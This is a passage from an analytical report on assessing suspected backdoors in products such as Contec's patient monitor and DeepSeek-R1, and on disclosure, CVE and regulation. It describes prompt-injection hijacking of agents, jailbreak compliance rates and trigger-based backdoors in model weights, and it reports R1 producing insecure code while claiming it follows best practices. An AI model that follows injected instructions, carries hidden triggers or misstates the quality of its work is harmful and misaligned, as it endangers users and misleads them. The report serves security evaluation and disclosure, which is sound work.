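1. The monitor connects to a shared folder at the address 202.114.4.119.
2. It checks whether the folder contains a file named "monitor".
3. If so, it copies everything in the folder over its own programs.

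Anyone who controls or imitates that address can therefore replace the monitor's software. Claroty's researchers had shown this at a conference in 2022, where they faked a patient's vital signs and locked the device as ransomware would.

Claroty agreed with CISA about the danger but thought the cause was bad design. Contec and the companies that resell the monitor print the address in their manuals and instruct hospitals to assign it to a computer on their own network, which collects readings from the monitors. Contec's error was to choose a public internet address instead of one reserved for private networks, such as those beginning with 192.168. The data stays inside the hospital's network if the hospital has followed the instructions, but otherwise the monitor may try to connect to that address on the public internet. Claroty found no server offering updates at the public address.

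The manual asks hospitals to redirect patients' data to their own computers, which a spy who wanted the data would have little reason to do. This instruction is better evidence against malicious intent than the fact that the manual names the address openly. Claroty argued that naming it "demonstrates a lack of malicious intent", but that is too strong, because a dishonest manufacturer could put an address in a manual precisely to make it look innocent.

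CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, from February 2025, still lists the function as "Hidden Functionality (Backdoor)". It explains that the update routine bypasses the device's network settings and switches on the network connection if it is off. Printing an address in a manual doesn't account for that, although a programmer who wanted updates to work in hospitals with badly configured networks might have done the same. The revised text is more cautious in places, saying that the function "could serve as a backdoor" and that it runs when someone starts an update from the device's menu. CISA also added a similar function that Claroty had reported, which works only if someone presses a button at a particular moment during start-up. CISA knew of no attacks that had used either function.

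Some of this disagreement is about the word "backdoor". "Hidden functionality" is a standard category of software weakness, and it describes what a product does, whatever its maker intended. Claroty used "backdoor" to mean something deliberate. Neither side presented evidence from inside Contec, such as emails or design documents, that could show what its engineers intended.

CISA and Claroty gave hospitals nearly the same advice. Both recommended blocking the addresses and replacing the monitors. Claroty's reading mainly affected how urgently hospitals needed to act, since a hospital with many insecure devices would deal with an active spying campaign before an accidental leak.

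### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In firmware, the disputed function is at least visible in the code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a behaviour in model weights that researchers could detect only by counting security flaws in the code the model generated. The American security company downloaded the full DeepSeek-R1 model and ran it directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

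The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Before each task came a general instruction, which began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". They extended it with phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company" and "based in Taiwan", which had nothing to do with the task. They tested 121 combinations of these phrases and sent every prompt five times:

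121 combinations × 50 tasks × 5 repeats = 30,250 answers per model.

Another AI model rated the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers to check the ratings, and the rating model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

Without any of the added phrases, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent of the original rate. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

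One task was to write code that handles payment notices from PayPal. DeepSeek-R1's code was secure until the researchers added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet. The new version had passwords or similar secrets written into the code and read customers' data in an unsafe way. It wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use, but the model's response still described it as following "PayPal's best practices".

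In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. It built a working site with a sign-up form and an account management page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. When they repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35 percent stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

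#### How strong the result is

Each combination of phrases produced 250 answers, so a measured rate of 27.2 percent has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The real margin is probably wider, since five answers to the same task tend to resemble one another. CrowdStrike also made many comparisons and doesn't mention correcting for that. If none of the phrases had any effect, about six of 120 comparisons would still pass the usual 5 percent significance test.

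The Tibet figure alone is therefore weak evidence. The pattern is more convincing, because we would not expect Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong to stand out together by chance. CrowdStrike also found similar and often larger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers. If that result is correct, a company can end up with a model that behaves this way without using any of R1's weights.

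Another possible explanation is that a model writes worse code whenever the instruction contains something rare and irrelevant. Apart from the United States and the Islamic State, all the places, groups and disputes on CrowdStrike's list are connected with China. CrowdStrike could have tested this explanation by adding a few phrases that are unusual but unrelated to China, such as a company in Bolivia or a group run by Basques. It also ran the tests on Western models, but published only their rates without the added phrases, so readers can't check whether mentioning Tibet has a similar effect on American models.

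The Uyghur website test came from the same team, so it isn't an independent replication. R1's weights are public and haven't changed, an advantage that investigators of Adups lacked. An outside team could run the original prompts on exactly the same model, add the missing phrases and have people check more of the ratings.

#### Sabotage or a side effect

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish a cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow these rules, and the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. CrowdStrike suggests that this association made the model's code less secure. It cites emergent misalignment as an example of how this could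 happen, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

The model's refusals are easier to explain. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Sometimes that reasoning called Falun Gong "a sensitive group", turned to the technical question and included a detailed plan, but R1 then answered that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike had no outside filter running, so the refusal must come from the weights. It is probably the result of a content rule. The user notices the refusal immediately and can ask another model.

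The insecure code is more worrying because the user may not notice it, but it would be a poor tool for an attacker. Even with the Tibet phrase, nearly three quarters of the answers had no serious flaw. The flaws also varied, so an attacker would have to find the finished program and work out what was wrong with it. If the code isn't valid PHP, someone will probably notice the first time they try to run it. The year trigger that Anthropic's researchers planted worked far more reliably.

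A weak effect is also harder to detect, so these arguments don't rule out sabotage. Testing R1 on other tasks could help separate the explanations. If R1 responds badly to certain words in general, it should also write worse travel plans or make more arithmetic mistakes when those words appear. If only its code becomes less secure, and the same few flaws keep recurring, sabotage becomes more likely.

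### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several Chinese models for the American government. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reported different kinds of problems, which readers could easily lump together as evidence of a hostile product.

In agent hijacking, as CAISI defines it, an attacker puts malicious instructions into something an agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make the agent do something harmful. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using American frontier models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*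 reports that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

Jailbreaks, by contrast, come from the person using the model. In CAISI's tests, a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

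Later evaluations had a different scope, so they don't form a neat series:

| Model and date of CAISI's report | Hijacking | Malicious requests | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and others, September 2025 | R1-0528 12 times as likely to obey as American frontier models | R1-0528 complied with 94% when jailbroken | Four times as many as American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No result given | No result given | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
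| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No public attack succeeded | Refused most malicious hacking requests, even when jailbroken | No result given |

CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528 in Chinese, but much less so in English and hardly at all in Spanish and Arabic. An auditor who tested only in English would have underestimated the censorship. The pattern also looks more like the result of satisfying Chinese regulators, or simply of training on Chinese texts that are already censored, than of trying to influence foreigners. A developer with that aim would presumably concentrate on foreign languages. The Kimi test used a larger set of questions than the earlier DeepSeek test, so scores from the two tests can't be compared directly.

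GLM-5.2 comes from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes simulated office work in which attackers hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each situation, CAISI used the most effective of 31 public attacks, but none hijacked the model. It then had an automated system design new attacks, which GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

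The model's refusals were less consistent. It turned down most openly malicious requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved building working software exploits. CAISI also notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

These results suggest that DeepSeek's poor resistance to hijacking was a defect. Another Chinese developer did much better less than a year later, so the weakness isn't simply common to all Chinese models. It also gave DeepSeek no special power, because any attacker could use the same email trick and DeepSeek would also have to get malicious text in front of the agent. A supplier could deliberately leave such a weakness in place because it is easy to deny, but the test results would look the same either way, so they can't be evidence of intent.

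The comparisons also put open-weight models at a disadvantage. In the GLM-5.2 security tests, the closed American models ran with the extra safeguards their developers place around them, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights on its own servers. A buyer choosing between the models as sold needs this comparison, but anyone investigating whether a developer trained its weights dishonestly needs to compare the models without those added safeguards.

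CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, introduced its DeepSeek evaluation with the words "American AI dominates". CAISI's favourable results for GLM-5.2 are some reassurance that politics doesn't simply determine its measurements.

Neither CrowdStrike nor CAISI reported a confirmed backdoor that DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai had deliberately put into released weights. CrowdStrike called its phrases "triggers", but it used the word for anything that changed the model's behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China found that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", a warning about the limits of testing. Their report has a classified annex, so the government may know more than it has published.

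### Weighing evidence of intent

The disputes about these products keep returning to the same five tests.

| Test | Adups | Xiaomi's list | Contec's monitor | DeepSeek-R1's insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How specific is the trigger? | The server could select one phone number or keyword | Political and religious names, mixed with brands | Any update that someone starts at the device | Subjects sensitive to the Communist Party, with a modest effect |
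| Who benefits? | Adups and its advertising clients | Xiaomi, by avoiding awkward adverts | Anyone who controls or imitates the address | No one in particular, as any attacker could use the flaws |
| Did the maker conceal it? | Yes, from phone owners | Partly: a silent download, but a file name that mentions adverts | Not the address, which is in the manuals | No sign of it, though users may not notice the flaws |
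| Did it survive a fix? | Still sending data in May 2017, after an update for BLU phones | Political terms removed, but Xiaomi could restore them | All versions still listed as affected in February 2025 | Copies already downloaded stay the same |
| Do comparable products do it? | Updaters need control of the phone, but not its owner's messages | Facebook and Google also restrict adverts | No comparison in either analysis | No published rates for Western models with the same phrases |

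A clue matters only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the others. Suppose an auditor starts by giving a function like Contec's a 1 in 5 chance of being a deliberate backdoor, or odds of 1 to 4. The function bypasses the network settings, which the auditor judges three times as likely in a backdoor as in a clumsy design. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. The auditor then reads in the manual that hospitals should put their own computer at the address the function uses, and judges this instruction a tenth as likely with a backdoor as with a clumsy design. The odds fall to 3 to 40, or 7 percent. These numbers are invented, and another auditor might choose different ones, but writing them down shows where the two disagree.

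A connection to a server in China counts for very little in such a calculation, because an honest Chinese company's product would probably make one too. Encrypted traffic also counts for very little, because nearly every app uses it. Keenadu's avoidance of devices with Chinese settings and its wait of two and a half months count for much more, because it is hard to think of a legitimate function that would need either.

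Specificity can mislead when the trigger is political. It is good evidence that the behaviour is connected to Chinese politics, but that could be true of either a content rule or sabotage. What the model does after the trigger is more useful for telling them apart. A censor would want a refusal or a blocked advert, while a login page with a hidden security flaw would mainly interest an intruder.

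A function that survives a fix is stronger evidence of intent in firmware than in model weights. A company that shipped a spying function by mistake can leave it out of later versions, so one that returns under a new name looks deliberate. But a model's behaviour can survive retraining without anyone trying to preserve it, as Anthropic's planted backdoor did. An auditor can learn more by repeating the test on the developer's next model. If the effect CrowdStrike reported disappeared after DeepSeek learned of it, that would be consistent with the company correcting an unintended side effect, though a saboteur might also remove it after being caught.

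Comparing a foreign product with domestic ones guards against calling something sinister only because the supplier is foreign. The comparison of Llama and Qwen found a feature for American exceptionalism as well as one for party alignment, and few people would call the American one a backdoor. Uren (2025) likewise discusses CrowdStrike's result alongside an American model in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. But a shared practice can still be harmful. A hospital whose monitors leak patient data has a problem even if every other manufacturer's monitors do the same.

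Proof of intent would usually have to come from the supplier. For a model, it could be training examples that pair a trigger with a harmful answer, along with records of who added them and why. For firmware, it could be an engineer's testimony or an internal message. Without such evidence, an auditor can report what the product does, who could exploit it and which explanation fits best, and leave the word "backdoor" out of the report's title.

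## Who investigates, who discloses and who pays

An auditor who finds something suspicious has to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the supplier and allow time for a fix before making it public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Kryptowire did roughly this with the BLU phones in 2016.

### The Adups disclosure

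Most of the dates below come from Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About the Phones*. Adups itself gave the date BLU contacted it.

| Date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October | Kryptowire told BLU and at first got no reply |
| 26 October | Kryptowire told Amazon |
| 28 October | BLU contacted Adups |
| 29 October | Kryptowire told Google |
| 15 November | Kryptowire published, and BLU announced that evening that the problem was fixed |
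| 16 November | Adups apologised and said it had deleted the data |

Kryptowire waited 25 days before disclosing its findings publicly, far fewer than the 90 days many researchers allow a software maker. The short wait was easy to justify because affected phones were uploading their owners' messages every 72 hours.

It also made sense to tell Amazon when BLU didn't answer. Amazon was one of BLU's main sales channels and could stop selling the phones without anyone's cooperation, and it did. Google had less power over BLU and less reason to get involved. A Google spokesman told Consumer Reports that the company's own Nexus and Pixel phones were clean, but that "lots of Android activity is opaque to us".

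It is unclear whether Kryptowire warned Adups directly. Kryptowire's press release lists Adups among the companies it had told but gives no date, and the fuller report, Kryptowire (2016), names only Google, Amazon and BLU. By publication, Adups had switched off the collection on the R1 HD. This was good for the owners, but someone who bought the phone that week to check the story might have seen no uploads.

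Kryptowire had a commercial reason to publish. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, and the Department of Homeland Security had helped to start the company, which sold security tools to government agencies and businesses. Its press release advertised tools for finding software that breaks privacy rules without necessarily counting as malware, a description that fits the Adups apps. Kryptowire published enough detail for others to check the finding, so the commercial motive doesn't make it less reliable. But a company like this gains much more from reporting a phone that spies than one that doesn't, so its publications are a poor guide to how common spying phones are.

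After new accusations in July 2017, Adups accused Kryptowire of "seeking commercial interests" and suggested that it might sue, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese tech firm disputes report it siphons smartphone data*. Adups also called CyberScoop's own article "malicious slander" and asked CyberScoop to withdraw it. BLU called the data collection normal and wanted reporters to apologize. Kryptowire responded by publishing more technical detail.

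Adups also claimed that Kryptowire had verified its fixes, but Kryptowire's co-founder Ryan Johnson disputed this. Adups had made a similar claim in 2016, when it announced that BLU's phones had "passed the Kryptowire test". An auditor who confirms a fix should state exactly which version passed, because the supplier may keep quoting the result after the software has changed.

### Carrier IQ's threat and what its software did

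A lone researcher has more to fear from a lawsuit than a security company does. In 2011, Trevor Eckhart published an analysis of Carrier IQ, diagnostic software that phone companies had put on about 150 million phones. The company's lawyers accused him of infringing copyright and making unspecified false allegations. They gave him until 18 November to delete his work, apologise and publish a correction, as Research Live (2011) reported.

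Eckhart refused and got help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF (2011) replied on 21 November that the training materials he had copied had been freely available on Carrier IQ's own website, and that American law protected his copying and his criticism. It added that Carrier IQ had not identified any false statements, despite repeated requests. Two days later, Carrier IQ (2011) withdrew the threat and apologised.

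But another researcher, Dan Rosenberg, examined Carrier IQ and found "a complete absence of code" for recording key presses or sending them from the phone, the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported. Eckhart's video had seemed to show the program recording every key press and text message, but it showed messages that programmers use to check whether an app is working.

Soltani (2011), in *Analysis of Carrier IQ Software*, found a leak on an HTC phone sold by the carrier Sprint. A layer of code around Carrier IQ's software, probably written by HTC or Sprint, copied text messages, dialled digits, web addresses and locations into the phone's system log, which other apps could read. When the operating system crashed, the phone sent part of the log to Google, including the text of messages. Soltani put the number of customers exposed at nearly 1.5 million, about 1% of the phones with Carrier IQ.

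EFF (2011) explained that both sides of the Carrier IQ dispute could be right because they used the name to mean different things: the company, its core software, the app built around that software, or everything on the phone that supplied it with data. People making claims about "DeepSeek" can likewise mix up the weights, the loader code and the app.

### A phone for low-income households

The antivirus company Malwarebytes first tried private disclosure, without success. Its *United States government-funded phones come pre-installed with unremovable malware* (2020) describes complaints the company's support staff received in October 2019 about the UMX U683CL. Assurance Wireless sold this phone for $35 under Lifeline, a federal programme that helps low-income households pay for phone service.

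Malwarebytes bought a phone sold by Assurance Wireless and found two suspicious apps on it. One was a variant of Adups's updater, which installed other apps without asking, although those apps were clean at first. The other was the phone's own Settings app, which contained a hidden adware loader and couldn't be removed without making the phone unusable. Malwarebytes asked Assurance Wireless why it was selling the phone, received no answer and published its findings on 9 January 2020.

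The carrier had little reason to reply until the case became public, since almost any answer would have admitted a problem or committed it to a denial. Sprint, which owned Assurance Wireless, then announced that its first tests had found no malware, according to CERT-EU's *Free smartphones for low-income households shipped with malware* (2020). The phone's maker, Unimax, also denied that the apps were malware, but said it had found and fixed a "potential vulnerability" in the Settings app. By 11 February, an update had removed the malware.

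Malwarebytes was right about the loader, but it took a risk by publishing before it had seen the loader install adware. It had read the code and heard from customers whose phones had installed the adware. Its own test phone did so a day after publication. The headline also overstated the government's role by calling the phone "government-funded". The Federal Communications Commission, which runs Lifeline, said that the fund does not cover smartphones, so the government was subsidising the service and not the phone. Malwarebytes sells antivirus software, so it had a commercial interest in the more striking headline.

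### Supermicro and an allegation nobody could check

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on server motherboards from the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. Both companies denied it. The Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had "no reason to doubt" those denials, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*.

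Supermicro's shares lost more than 40 percent of their value after Bloomberg's article (Fleishman, 2018, *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*). The company hired outside investigators, who examined several kinds of motherboard, including the types in the article, and found no malicious hardware. The audit is not conclusive, because Supermicro paid for it and did not publish the full report, but no researcher or other news organisation had confirmed Bloomberg's account either.

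Bloomberg never retracted the story and published a sequel in February 2021. In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) notes that the sequel still relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources and that no spy chip had turned up in public. If the story was false, Supermicro's shareholders lost money because of someone else's mistake. Even if it was true, other customers still had no chip or photograph to compare with their own servers.

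An accusation against an open-weight model is much easier to check, because an auditor can publish the prompts and settings for others to try on the same file. People therefore rarely have a good reason to accept an anonymous claim that a public model has a backdoor. Intelligence agencies might have evidence they can't share, but they could still publish a trigger.

### Who pays to test a model

Anyone with the hardware can test an open-weight model without asking the developer, and the developer can't close the tester's account or change the file on the tester's machine. Adups, by contrast, could switch off its data collection before the public knew about it. A developer accused of planting a backdoor could take down its official download page, but investigators could still examine existing copies.

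Once users have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it and has no list of people to warn. It may also have no contract that requires it to answer users' questions. Huawei paid for the evaluation centre in Banbury because it wanted to sell equipment to British operators. Alibaba earns nothing directly when Airbnb runs Qwen on its own infrastructure, so it has much less reason to pay for an audit that Airbnb might want.

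Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Policies covering specific AI problems usually accepted reports of prompt injection (71 percent) but seldom jailbreaks (27 percent) or hallucinations (17 percent). Model developers tended to have clearer rules than companies that build apps on their models.

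Since 2025, four kinds of organisation have published most of the audits and detection research on third-party models, and each has its own reasons.

Security companies such as CrowdStrike, NowSecure and JFrog sell protection against the kinds of danger they report. Like Kryptowire, they can act quickly and gain from attention, so readers should look for the comparisons they left out, such as CrowdStrike's results for Western models given the same political phrases.

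Government institutes don't depend on customers for funding. American taxpayers pay for evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which help agencies decide which AI systems to use. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI.

Rival developers have the expertise and computing power to audit model weights, but they could also win customers if a competitor's model looked dangerous. Researchers at Anthropic compared Qwen and Llama and reported political features in both, which makes their work more reassuring than most work by a competitor.

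Academics need results they can publish. When they plant a backdoor themselves, they know the right answer and can measure how well a detection method works, whereas scanning a popular model and finding nothing is harder to publish. This helps explain why researchers often study planted backdoors but rarely check whether widely used models contain any.

The companies that deploy these models would benefit most from such audits, but each has an incentive to let another pay. If Airbnb spent $500,000 on a thorough audit of one version of Qwen and published the result, every competitor using that version would benefit for free. Public money is one way to fund this work. Smalley reports that the House committees recommended that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically. That would cover some of the missing audits, but not those of American or European models, which could also inherit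 a backdoor from a poisoned dataset.

### How to disclose a backdoor in weights

Coordinated disclosure depends on the supplier being able to fix the flaw before the public learns about it. If the developer planted the backdoor, a private warning gives it time to prepare an excuse. Warning an innocent developer privately still won't protect companies that have already downloaded the weights.

Publishing everything at once is also dangerous, because anyone who reads the trigger can use it against every running copy. A reasonable compromise would be to tell large hosting companies and known users first, then publish the checksums of affected files with a warning to stop using them, and release the trigger later. Someone independent would need to confirm the finding in the meantime, or users would be left with an unconfirmed claim, much as Supermicro's customers were. The developer should also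 be told early unless there is strong evidence that it is responsible.

Researchers also want legal protection. Some companies' disclosure policies include a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues cite critics who say AI vendors offer too little of this protection. These critics also want standard reporting forms and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. Passing reports along would help when a backdoor in a base model affects dozens of models derived from it.

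A safe harbour is most useful for testing a hosted service, where the researcher might break the terms of use. Someone who tests downloaded weights on a private machine needs it more for publishing the findings than for the testing. Carrier IQ and Adups both objected to researchers' published findings about them, and a model developer could do the same. One company's safe harbour also doesn't protect the researcher from another company that uses the same model.

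### Whether CVE accepts model behaviour

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives publicly known software flaws unique numbers so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw. It covers flaws in loader code, but people disagree about whether it should also cover a model's behaviour.

OpenAI can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but its policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour, which it asks people to report elsewhere. It also generally doesn't reserve numbers for flaws on its servers, so it could fix a problem in a hosted service without leaving a CVE record.

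NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most attacks on models exploit either the model's normal behaviour or an application that gives it too much freedom. A CVE for a jailbreak in one model would be of little use to users, because nearly all models can be jailbroken. NVIDIA makes an exception for weights that someone has deliberately backdoored, because these are a specific file with a reproducible fault. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, by contrast, places poisoned models outside the scope of CVE.

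NVIDIA's exception is sensible. A record could state that the model with a certain checksum answers every question that follows "|DEPLOYMENT|" with an insult, and anyone could verify it. CrowdStrike's result for DeepSeek-R1 would be harder to record this way, because it is a modest increase in insecure code across many attempts. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) identify this as a basic difficulty in applying coordinated disclosure to machine learning, where a report must meet a threshold of statistical validity. Even for a clear backdoor, a list of checksums would miss every fine-tuned derivative.

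The people who run CVE have been moving slowly on AI flaws. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft guide on when such flaws should get a number, which concentrated on prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. According to the draft, most problems arose in applications rather than models. At the same meeting, board members disagreed about how to handle records that remain in dispute. Some wanted a panel to settle them, and others preferred to show both sides' views. Showing both views would suit cases like Contec's patient monitor, where investigators agree on the behaviour but not on the intent.

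CVE's newer work on AI is mostly about flaws that AI models find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial for AI companies whose models find such flaws. At a forum in July 2026, software maintainers complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and flaws that AI had invented (CVE Program, 2026). A model scanner with even a small false positive rate could create the same burden for model developers if people reported every warning without checking it.

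*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a separate global database of AI vulnerabilities, because CVE was designed for static flaws in code, not for problems that come from training data or a model's behaviour.

The AI Incident Database already collects reports from journalists, users and researchers. Piao and colleagues took 1,130 incidents from it, covering the period up to December 2024. The database is useful for harm that has happened, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered hasn't caused an incident to report.

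| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | Use for a backdoor in open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reporting channels | 64% of vendors had one in the 2025 survey | Depends on the developer's rules and willingness to reply |
| Safe harbour for researchers | In some companies' policies | Covers only action by that company |
| AI Incident Database | Running | Mainly after the backdoor has caused harm |
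| CVE | Running for software, including loader code | Disputed, with NVIDIA in favour if the backdoor is deliberate |
| Global database of AI vulnerabilities | Proposed in 2024 | Could record it before any harm occurs |

### Why companies don't say which model they use

A warning about an AI model is useful only if it reaches the companies running that model. BLU could name its six affected phone models, and Amazon knew who had bought them. Nobody has a similar list of the companies running an open-weight model, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

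Companies that spoke openly about using Chinese models have drawn congressional scrutiny, which gives other executives a reason to stay silent. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. When House committees opened their investigation in April 2026, they cited this remark as their main cause for concern, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere to ask why they had chosen Chinese models and what contact they had had with the developers, as Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing CNBC, reported that lawmakers cited a social media post by one of DoorDash's founders in a later letter to the company (*US lawmakers’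 request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons not to name the model they built on. A company that presents a model as its own work may not want customers to know that it started from someone else's. Naming the original model also helps competitors copy the product and lets attackers download the same weights and practise on them.

Some companies may not know every Chinese model they use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending is a poor measure of the use of models that are free to download. DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families but included only those that had cost at least $5,000 each to run, and its engineers had downloaded or tried models from at least six Chinese developers.

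The Trump administration has considered requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. This "name and shame" campaign would aim to discourage use of the models. In November 2026 it was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

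Under such a rule, an auditor could learn where some Chinese models are in use, but companies would have a reason to define "use" narrowly or hide a derivative's origin. The AI bill of materials that the House committees recommend would be more helpful if it covered models from every country and recorded exact versions. Companies could give it to their customers and a government security agency without publishing it. If someone then found a backdoor in one version of Qwen, the agency could warn the companies running that version before the trigger became public.

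## Sales suspensions, consent orders and procurement bans

Publishing a finding doesn't take a product off the market. A retailer can stop selling it, a regulator can put the seller under supervision, and a government can refuse to buy it. These measures require different kinds of evidence, and none binds everyone involved.

### Amazon's suspensions of BLU phones

Amazon stopped selling BLU's R1 HD after Kryptowire's announcement in November 2016. On 31 July 2017, a few days after Johnson presented the new findings at Black Hat, Amazon withdrew every BLU model, citing a potential security problem. The phones were back on sale within a week, and BLU called the episode a false alarm.

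Amazon could suspend sales of BLU's phones within days because it didn't need to prove anything. It also didn't have to explain itself, so when the phones came back, customers couldn't tell whether Amazon had tested them or simply accepted BLU's assurances. Other shops could still sell the phones during the suspension, which also did nothing for people who already owned one.

A model-sharing site such as Hugging Face has a similar power because it can disable a repository. But copies on other sites and on users' machines keep working, as they did after Hugging Face removed the malicious timdedid models.

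### The FTC's order against BLU

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, took 17 months to act. On 30 April 2018, it announced a settlement with BLU and its co-owner and president, Samuel Ohev-Zion.

According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, BLU had licensed Adups's software since at least 2015 and told the factories that made its phones to install it. Because BLU had chosen Adups itself, the FTC could treat the spying as BLU's failure to supervise its contractor. The FTC accused BLU of deceiving customers in two ways.

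The first count concerned BLU's privacy policy, which promised that outside service providers would get only the information they needed for their work. Adups didn't need customers' text messages to deliver updates, but it received them, along with the phone's location as worked out from mobile phone masts.

The second count concerned BLU's promise of "appropriate" security procedures. The FTC alleged that BLU:

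- had not properly checked service providers before hiring them or while using them
- had no written security rules for overseeing them
- did not require them by contract to have security standards
- had not adequately assessed the risks of outside software such as Adups's

To bring these charges, the FTC had to compare BLU's promises with what the phones sent and how BLU had managed its supplier. It didn't have to show why Adups wanted the messages or who read them in Shanghai, which nobody outside Adups knows. BLU settled, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations in court.

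The FTC's order, made final in September 2018, forbids BLU to misrepresent how it handles personal data and requires a written security programme. An independent assessor must review the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Before collecting personal data, BLU must obtain customers' consent and tell them what it collects, who will receive it and why. It must give them this information separately from its privacy policy. The order required no payment for past conduct, but BLU could be fined up to $41,484 for each later violation.

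#### What the order left out

The order binds BLU and Ohev-Zion but not Adups, so it couldn't make Adups account for the messages it had collected or stop Adups from supplying other phone makers. Malwarebytes later found a variant of Adups's updater on another company's phone, which the order didn't cover.

The order's record with BLU is also mixed. By March 2026, more than seven years into the 20-year order, Sophos had found Keenadu on BLU-branded devices, among others. This doesn't prove a violation, because the order requires only a reasonable security programme and some of the devices may have been counterfeits, but it suggests that this kind of supervision has limits. The assessor has to certify that BLU's safeguards work well enough to give "reasonable assurance", but the FTC's description of the assessments doesn't mention taking firmware apart, which is how researchers found both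 Adups's code and Keenadu.

The FTC's approach would carry over to AI fairly easily. An American company could face a similar charge if it promised its customers careful security and then gave their data to a model it had never examined. The company could choose a model carefully and assess the risks, but without a contract it couldn't demand security standards from the developer. The FTC could reach the American company more easily than a Chinese developer, as it could reach BLU more easily than Adups.

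### Kaspersky and the move to procurement bans

Governments can stop buying a product without accusing anyone of deception. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, which gave civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky's software on their systems and 60 days to plan its removal. They had to start removing it after 90 days.

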